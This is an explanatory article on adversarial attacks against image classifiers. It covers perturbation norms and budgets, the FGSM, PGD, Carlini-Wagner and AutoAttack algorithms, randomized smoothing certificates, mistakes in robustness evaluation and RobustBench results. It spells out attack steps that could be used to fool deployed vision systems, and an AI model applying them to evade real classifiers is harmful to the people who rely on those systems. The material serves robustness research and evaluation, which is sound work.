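# Additive-noise adversarial attacks, image fidelity and semantic change

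## Adversarial examples and the two assumptions behind a small perturbation

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. With images, the usual method is to change the pixel values of an ordinary photograph slightly, so that the model outputs a different label but a person notices nothing. In a standard example, an image-recognition network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after the change. The array of changes is called the perturbation, written δ. An additive-noise attack searches directly for δ while capping or minimising its size. The perturbation is called noise because it looks like faint static, but it is not random. The attacker computes it, usually for one particular image and one particular model.

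Researchers use such attacks to test for failures that a model's ordinary test score does not measure, such as mislabeling a photograph after a change nobody can see. They can report the size of the change as a number, but its meaning depends on a few definitions and on two assumptions that papers often leave unstated.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which can be divided by 255 to give a number between 0 and 1. A 28×28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, a 32×32 colour thumbnail is a list of 3,072, and a 224×224 colour photograph is a list of 150,528. We call the list x and its length d.

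A classifier f takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed set, normally by computing a score for every label and picking the highest. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model scores the correct label y poorly. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker can therefore increase the loss by raising values with large positive entries and lowering values with large negative ones. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, also computes this gradient efficiently.

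The altered image is x′ = x + δ, and it must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. In its usual form the attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ, a measure of its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker may use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences.

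Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain how tiny changes can have a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, so adding δ shifts the score by w·δ. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of values. The cap on each value stays fixed as images get bigger, while the shift grows with d. With ε at 1/255, a single grey level, the shift is about 3m for the 784-value digit and about 590m for the 150,528-value photograph. Different models have different weights, so these figures do not show how vulnerable two real systems would be. Random noise has much less effect because its effects on the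 score mostly cancel, and the expected value of w·δ is zero. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to accumulate in the same way.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can reach

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's access to the model and the changes the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Some of the security literature, including the review *Wild Patterns* (2017), calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific".

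Access to the model varies more. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. Few real attackers have this much access, but assuming it tests the system against a worst-case adversary, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. With query-only access, the attacker submits images and reads the answers. A score-based attack uses the confidence values that the model returns, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label. Both need repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, according to NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they can inspect, then sends the result to the real target, hoping it works there too. Papers often call both query-only and transfer attacks "black-box", although the attacker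 needs very different things for each.

These categories also give a simple check on reported results. A white-box attacker can do anything a query-only attacker can, and a successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so a defence should never look better against the attacker with more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that violates this rule a hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, for example because the attack algorithm got stuck in a local optimum.

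### The discovery in 2013

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to attack more powerful models.

One group came from computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then altered a correctly classified 3 step by step down the gradient of the classifier's score. They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel, and the classifier reliably labelled the result a 7. In their practical test, on detecting malicious PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier. An attacker using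 a surrogate classifier trained on only 100 samples did nearly as well. Neural networks looked considerably harder to evade in the PDF tests, apparently because the gradient was close to zero over large regions and the search could not start.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made that last result much less reassuring. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that produced the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They report succeeding for every sample on every network they studied. In one experiment, they altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure they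 define for their digit experiments, it equals less than two grey levels.

The first surprise was that the networks tolerated random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Accurate networks were expected to be stable close to the images they handled well, and they were stable under random noise.

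The second surprise was that the perturbations carried over to other models. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the test images perturbed against the first, a modest increase over the 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they scaled the perturbations up to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The perturbations were therefore not exploiting an accident of one training run, and their carrying over to other models makes transfer attacks possible.

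The cause of adversarial examples is still under discussion. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they sit in "pockets" of very low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, even though they lie close to nearly every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this explanation unnecessary and attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Recent theoretical work, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still starts from the observation that x and x′ can look identical.

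### The two assumptions

Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to be robust because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image." That sentence combines two claims, and the usual practice of testing with additive noise rests on both:

- If the norm of δ is small enough, x and x + δ look alike to a person.
- If two images look alike to a person, the same label is correct for both.

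The standard score depends directly on these two assumptions. An evaluator computes δ for each test image x, runs the model on x + δ and counts an error whenever the output differs from the label y. Robust accuracy is the share of images without an error. But people assigned y after looking at x, and nobody has checked whether it still fits x + δ. If the perturbation has changed what a person would call the picture, the evaluator counts the sensible answer as an error.

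The first assumption is an empirical claim about human vision, and it can hold only for particular norms, budgets and kinds of image. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split it into two conditions. A small norm is *sufficient* if every image within the budget looks like the original, and *necessary* if every image that looks like the original lies within the budget. Evaluators need sufficiency for their test images to be valid, but they need necessity only if they want to claim that a model which passes the test is safe against every change people would overlook. Sharif and colleagues conclude that common norms and budgets guarantee neither condition, which does not mean that any particular attack produced bad images.

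The second assumption is nearly true by definition if "alike" means indistinguishable, since the label is whatever people say the picture shows. It becomes less reliable if "alike" only means similar. For example, two short strokes that close the gaps in a 3 turn it into an 8, though most of the pixels stay the same.

Researchers sometimes skip the first assumption and infer directly from a small norm that the label is unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the range from black to white and plainly visible. They argued that each pixel of a digit roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a reasonable argument that the label is unchanged, but it doesn't support a claim that the change is imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that the perturbations in more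 recent defence papers were usually large enough to see. Researchers may therefore cite a small-sounding ε to claim either that the image looks the same or only that its label is unchanged, and the two claims need different evidence.

### Fidelity, naturalness and label

"Looks fine to a human" can mean at least three different things.

Fidelity is how close an altered image is to its original, so judging it requires both images. Naturalness is how well an image passes as an unmodified photograph when the viewer has no original to compare it with. A change is label-preserving if people still give the altered image its original label. A faithful copy of a crude collage has high fidelity but low naturalness, because it still looks like a collage. A flawless photograph of a wolf is natural but can't serve as a test image for the label "husky". If a photograph of a car is turned upside down and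 covered in scratches, it is neither faithful nor natural, but people still label it a car.

Gilmer and colleagues reached nearly the same division by asking what attackers need. Their "indistinguishable perturbation" demands perfect fidelity. Their "non-suspicious input" only has to look real: in one of their scenarios, people banned from an area get past face-recognition cameras and human guards in disguise, and there is no original for the guards to compare. Their "content-preserving perturbation" may be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a large border to defeat automatic copyright matching, and the audience will put up with it as long as they can watch the fight. (This is stricter than keeping a label, since it has to remain that particular fight.)

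They could not find a compelling real system in which an attacker needs the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. This is a serious objection to presenting robustness to small-norm perturbations as security. It matters less to someone using the attack as a measurement, who wants high fidelity mainly as an easy way to ensure that the label has not changed.

These distinctions are easily lost in retelling. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites the same scheme as imperceptible, content-preserving and unconstrained perturbations, omitting naturalness.

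### A changed output and a changed picture

A semantic change to an image is a change in something a person would name, such as the colour, shape, pose, background or object. An attack that changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" usually doesn't make the image more gibbon-like. The picture still shows the same panda in the same place.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to separate 3s from 7s. The signs of such a model's weights determine the most damaging perturbation under a per-pixel cap, so the whole perturbation can be inspected. With the cap at 0.25, it raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person who sees the perturbation as an image cannot recognise any connection to 3s and 7s. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarises one common explanation, that perturbations alter features that predict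 the label well for a network but mean nothing to people. The paper also notes that perturbations are closer to human perception for models trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training.

An attacker can also build the semantic change into the attack's objective. Biggio and colleagues attacked an image of the digit 3 in two ways. The first only lowered the classifier's score for "3", and the resulting image resembled a 7 weakly at best. The second also rewarded closeness to real examples of 7, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The classifier labeled both images "7", so its output did not distinguish them.

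The terminology is also confusing. Li and colleagues call recolouring an image a "semantic-preserving" perturbation in one place and a "semantic" one in another. Both terms make sense if the first refers to the object and the second to its colour. Changing a red car to blue in a photograph is a semantic change because a person would describe the car as blue, but it is label-preserving because they would still call it a car.

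## Choosing the norm and budget, and computing the perturbation

In the standard test for imperceptible perturbations, the attacker receives one test image and has white-box access to the model. The attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label after a change whose norm is at most ε. The attacker can't choose an easier image or exceed the budget, even if the result would look ordinary. A robust accuracy figure therefore applies to one norm and one budget, and it means very little unless both are stated.

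### Three norms and the usual budgets

Let δᵢ be the change to the i-th of an image's d values. The three common measures of size are:

- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Under an L0 budget, the attacker can turn a few values from black to white but must leave the rest alone. Under an L-infinity budget every value may change, but none by much. An L2 budget lets the attacker choose between a few large changes and many small ones. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. Papers on colour images also often count pixels instead of values, so a pixel altered in red, green and blue counts once.)

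A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. For any perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, and for the 32×32 colour images in CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Moving every value by the L-infinity cap of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that L2 budget can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity cap. Some images are therefore allowed under one budget but not the other, and a model can do well under one and badly under the other.

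The 8/255 budget goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. They used 0.3 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity but ran no viewing experiment to choose the numbers, and they named better measures of similarity as a direction for future research.

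The other budgets look more like conventions that spread through shared code and rankings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, was ranking CIFAR-10 models at L2 0.5 by late 2020. It also uses 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and toolkits such as *EasyRobust* (2025) test at the same value. Both budgets match models in a code library that Mądry's group released in 2019, and may come from there. The 16/255 common in research on transfer attacks was the upper limit in an attack-and-defence contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Transfer attacks need the larger budget. When Mądry and colleagues transferred perturbations from an ordinary network to their robust one at 8/255, the robust network's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to about 86%.

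| Images | Norm | Usual budget | Largest possible L2 length | Associated with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | L-infinity | 0.3 | 8.4 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | L-infinity | 8/255 | 1.74 | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 224×224 colour | L-infinity | 4/255 | 6.1 | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, transfer attacks | L-infinity | 16/255 | 24.3 | NIPS 2017 contest |

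The choice of budget can matter more than the choice of defence. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255 for one small network design and one method of adversarial training. For this reason, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests its models at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 instead of the usual single value. At any given budget, how visible the change is depends on the image and the viewer.

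### Why the field settled on norms

The simplest advantage is that anyone with the original and altered images can check a claim by subtracting one from the other and comparing the largest difference with ε. The check doesn't require a panel of viewers to agree that the change is small.

A norm also gives model builders something to train against. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

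minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack from the previous section. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model is trained on the worst permitted version of each image. The trainer attacks every batch of images, then updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss at the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, a small enough step against this gradient reduces the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine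 times that of an ordinary step.

The third advantage of norms is that they allow proofs. An attack can show that a model fails, but if one attack does not succeed, a better one might, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's output.

The best-known certificate is randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It works with almost any classifier f. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the label that wins most often. Suppose f gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every δ with

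‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, think of the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on x. Adding δ slides the cloud by a distance ‖δ‖₂. The worst arrangement for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the winning label on one side, so that the attacker pushes the cloud straight across. The probability of the winning label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half exactly at the radius above. No other arrangement loses probability faster.

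With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. That covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but not an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a defender who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of error can only conclude that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images noisier, which usually lowers p.

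Other methods give proofs under L-infinity. RobustBench lists a small network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under the leaderboard's standard attack, so the true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The drawback is that the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinarily trained network on the same list.

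Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that few real attackers are limited to small perturbations. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, whatever the value of ε. They also noted that an attacker who can choose the starting image doesn't need a perturbation, because they can use an ordinary image that the model already misclassifies. Training for robustness under a norm can help this second attacker by making the model less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in the L-infinity ranking, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. A security team would need a reason to think its attackers are confined to small perturbations before accepting this loss of accuracy.

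### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, and clip resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this step would be the best possible L-infinity attack. Under an L2 budget, the equivalent step is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. It puts most of the change in the pixels to which the model is most sensitive.

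A linear model of a CIFAR-10 image shows how much the direction matters. Take 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 and with any mixture of signs, and let ε be 8/255, about 0.0314. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The aligned attack has √d, or about 55, times the typical effect of random noise, even though both perturbations have exactly the same size under all three norms. To match it, random noise would typically need a cap of about 1.7, which is impossible when values only run from 0 to 1. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to attack.

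With an L2 budget of 0.5, the best attack on the same model shifts the score by 0.5 × ‖w‖₂ = 0.5 × 0.554, or about 0.28. Under L0, changing one value from black to white shifts the score by at most 0.01, so matching the L-infinity attack would take at least 97 such changes. Clipping weakens all of these attacks a little, since a value that is already white can't get brighter.

FGSM is enough to defeat an undefended network. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. FGSM is a poor test of a defended network because it uses only the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may point in a different direction a short distance away.

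### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (It is gradient ascent on the loss, and the name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.) The update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point. For L-infinity, a run goes as follows:

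1. Start from x plus a random perturbation with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to exactly ε away, then clip to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then restart from new random points if time allows. The image counts as broken if any run produces a wrong label.

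Suppose a value in the original image is at grey level 100, the budget is 8 levels and each step is 2. If the run begins at the original value and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value reaches 108 in four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. A value that starts at 252 stops at 255, the maximum grey level. Under L2, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the attacker instead projects by multiplying the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction.

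The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so this was not guaranteed to work. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who only uses gradients will not do much better than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. They measured 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD in 2017, and RobustBench lists the model at 44.04% under a much heavier attack. The conjecture doesn't hold for every model, as the failures below show.

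The number of steps also affects measured accuracy. The same model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Part of the gap between the two PGD results may arise because seven steps of 2 levels can move a value by at most 14 levels, so a value that starts near one end of the permitted 16-level range may not reach the other. On MNIST, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

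### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 starts from the other end and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In its untargeted L2 form it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Z_y − max over i≠y of Zᵢ , −κ )

Zᵢ is the model's raw score for label i, before conversion to a probability. The second term is positive while the correct label y has the highest score. It stops falling once another label leads by a margin κ, which the attacker usually sets to 0. The attack uses raw scores because the gap between them keeps changing with the pixels even when the model is very confident. The gradient of the usual training loss can vanish in that case because the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1.

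The attack keeps every value valid without clipping by writing the altered image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. It also has to find the constant c. If c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and the label never changes, and if c is too large, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore runs the search repeatedly, adjusts c by binary search, and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) runs an attack of this form for 100 iterations with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its own step sizes.

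The search returns a distance for each image, not just whether an attack succeeds at one budget. An evaluator can count how many distances exceed each ε to get the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget from one set of runs. The distances are upper bounds, since the search may have missed a smaller perturbation. An evaluator who needs the result at only one budget can use the Carlini-Wagner loss inside PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did. Thirty steps of this attack left their CIFAR-10 model with 46.8% accuracy, almost the same as ordinary PGD.

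### Rounding to 8 bits

All of these attacks compute pixel values as decimals, but image files usually store whole numbers. If the test concerns images that someone could save and send, the evaluator should round each value in x′ to the nearest grey level, run the model again and report that result.

Rounding to whole pixel levels does not weaken FGSM at 8/255, which moves each value by exactly eight levels. It usually weakens PGD only a little, because PGD pushes many values to the edge of the budget and raises the loss as high as it can. A minimum-norm attack is more vulnerable, because it stops just past the point where the label changes. Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, which adds an error with a typical L2 length of about 0.06 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.44 on a 224×224 photograph. The error's direction is more or less random, so it has little effect on the score, but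 even a small effect can restore the original label. When rounding spoiled a result, Carlini and Wagner searched nearby whole-number images. A slightly larger κ also helps.

Rounding can also push a perturbation over the budget. Several papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is 7.9 grey levels, and RobustBench marks the entries that did so. If an attacker uses the full 0.031 and then rounds to whole grey levels, the change becomes 8 levels and exceeds the stated cap. The effect on accuracy is small, but it matters when comparing defences that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

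### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose the step size, the loss and the number of restarts, and bad choices make a defence look better. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual training loss (cross-entropy) with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far.
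- APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss and aims at several wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation. It treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat, steps to the nearest point on it and pulls back towards the original image.
- Square uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches and keeps a change if the scores move the right way.

The loss in APGD-T addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. If a defender multiplies all of a model's raw scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probabilities round to 0 and 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy disappears. The alternative, in its untargeted form, is

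−( Z_y − max over i≠y of Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports very different results from the four attacks on one face-recognition network, which had a defence intended to protect its training data. The network was 95.0% accurate on unaltered images. At ε = 0.031, its accuracy fell to 88.8% under Square alone, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of APGD and zero under the full ensemble. An evaluator who had run only Square, the query-based attack, could therefore have reported that the defence was almost perfect.

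The evaluation called "AutoAttack" can vary between papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three attacks and a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and notes that its accuracies are roughly half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. At a robust accuracy of 70%, sampling also adds a standard error of about 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.4 points on about 1,000, so a one-point lead on a small subset is weak evidence of greater robustness unless both models were tested on the same images.

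### How an evaluation goes wrong

Most mistakes inflate robust accuracy, because a failed attack is counted as a successful defence. The simplest is stopping the attack too early. If accuracy is still falling when the evaluator doubles the steps or adds restarts, the reported figure is too high. But more steps of the same attack may not be enough to correct it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 model scored 51.31% at 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two methods nearly agree for other models. Bartoldson and colleagues put the usual difference at about one point when PGD uses 40 steps and the Carlini-Wagner loss. The evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, so PGD alone is best kept for quick checks during development.

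Masked gradients are harder to deal with. A defence masks gradients when it makes them zero, noisy or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Training against FGSM can do this by accident. The network sometimes learns to resist that one attack by distorting the loss close to each training image, but other attacks still break it easily. In the same 2025 paper, a network trained with FGSM at 12/255 labelled 80.23% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues also found that their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD at larger budgets.

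The best warning sign of misleading gradients is a weaker attack that beats a stronger one, the "hardness inversion" described in the previous section. One clear example on RobustBench is a classifier built around a neural ODE, a component that processes the image by solving a differential equation. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% under perturbations transferred from the ordinary robust network it was built from, so its gradients must have been misleading. The testing tool described in *Auto-ART* (2026) automatically flags this problem when white-box and black-box results differ by more than 0.15.

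Another useful check is to raise ε until the attack must succeed. Mądry and colleagues point out that with ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which could only mean that the attack was too weak. The test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the defence.

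Some errors come simply from applying the budget on the wrong scale. Many models rescale their inputs before the first layer, typically dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the evaluator applies ε = 8/255 after that rescaling, the pixels change by about two grey levels instead of eight. The evaluator can quickly detect this by subtracting the saved images from the originals.

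Standard attacks can miss weaknesses in some kinds of defence, so RobustBench excludes several of these, including models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere and models with randomised outputs. For the rest, it records the lowest accuracy found by any attack, including adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. One common adaptive technique, BPDA, runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any component that has no useful gradient.

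BPDA changes the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations inside an already robust network. Under AutoAttack it seemed to improve three of the listed networks, but all three ended up slightly below the original once attackers used BPDA:

| Network under MeanSparse | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
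| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

It seems likely that the add-on contributed no real robustness in these cases.

### The best robust accuracy in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 is 73.71%, from the largest model of Bartoldson and colleagues, who published it in 2024 and rounded it to 74%. It still led the ranking in April 2026, and Bunzel found in July 2026 that no model on the leaderboard was newer than 2024. Progress was already slow before 2024, as the best figure in late 2020 was 65.87%.

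For CIFAR-100, the best figure at 8/255 is 42.66%. Bunzel gives top AutoAttack results of 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255 and 87.28% for CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Both models use MeanSparse, so it would be safer to treat their scores as provisional until someone attacks the models with BPDA.

The leaderboard may have stalled partly because researchers have stopped submitting to it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That would be a new record, but the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. That is well above any ImageNet figure in Bunzel's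 list, but the figures are comparable only if both tests used the same budget. Neither result has a leaderboard record of independent attempts to lower it, and the MeanSparse figures show why such attempts matter.

The amount of computation required is probably another reason for the slow progress. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predicted from a series of smaller models that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. They attribute the ceiling largely to attacked images that no longer fit their original labels, so part of the gap between 74% and 100% may come from these images rather than from model errors.

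## Working out how similar the two images must be

A budget limits the size of the perturbation, so an evaluator can calculate the minimum similarity between the original and altered images before running any attack. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which engineers also use to grade compressed images. The calculation is exact, but it is weak evidence of what people see, and the experiments with viewers only partly agree.

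### From a budget to a PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change per value, and the PSNR expresses it in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / d and PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer copy. Under an L-infinity budget no squared change exceeds ε², so their average can't exceed it either. It follows that MSE ≤ ε², and therefore

PSNR ≥ −20 log₁₀ ε

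Multiplying the MSE bound by d and taking the square root gives ε√d, the formula that gives the largest L2 length for each L-infinity budget in the previous section.

| Budget | Largest MSE | Lowest PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 4/255 | 0.00025 | 36.1 dB |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0.00098 | 30.1 dB |
| L-infinity 16/255 | 0.0039 | 24.0 dB |
| L-infinity 0.3 (MNIST) | 0.09 | 10.5 dB |
| L2 0.5 (CIFAR-10) | 0.00008 | 40.9 dB |

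Doubling an L-infinity budget lowers the minimum PSNR by 6 dB, whatever the size of the image. For a fixed L2 budget, the minimum is higher for larger images because a perturbation of the same length is spread over more values. An L2 budget of 0.5 guarantees at least 40.9 dB on CIFAR-10 and would guarantee at least 57.8 dB on a 224×224 photograph.
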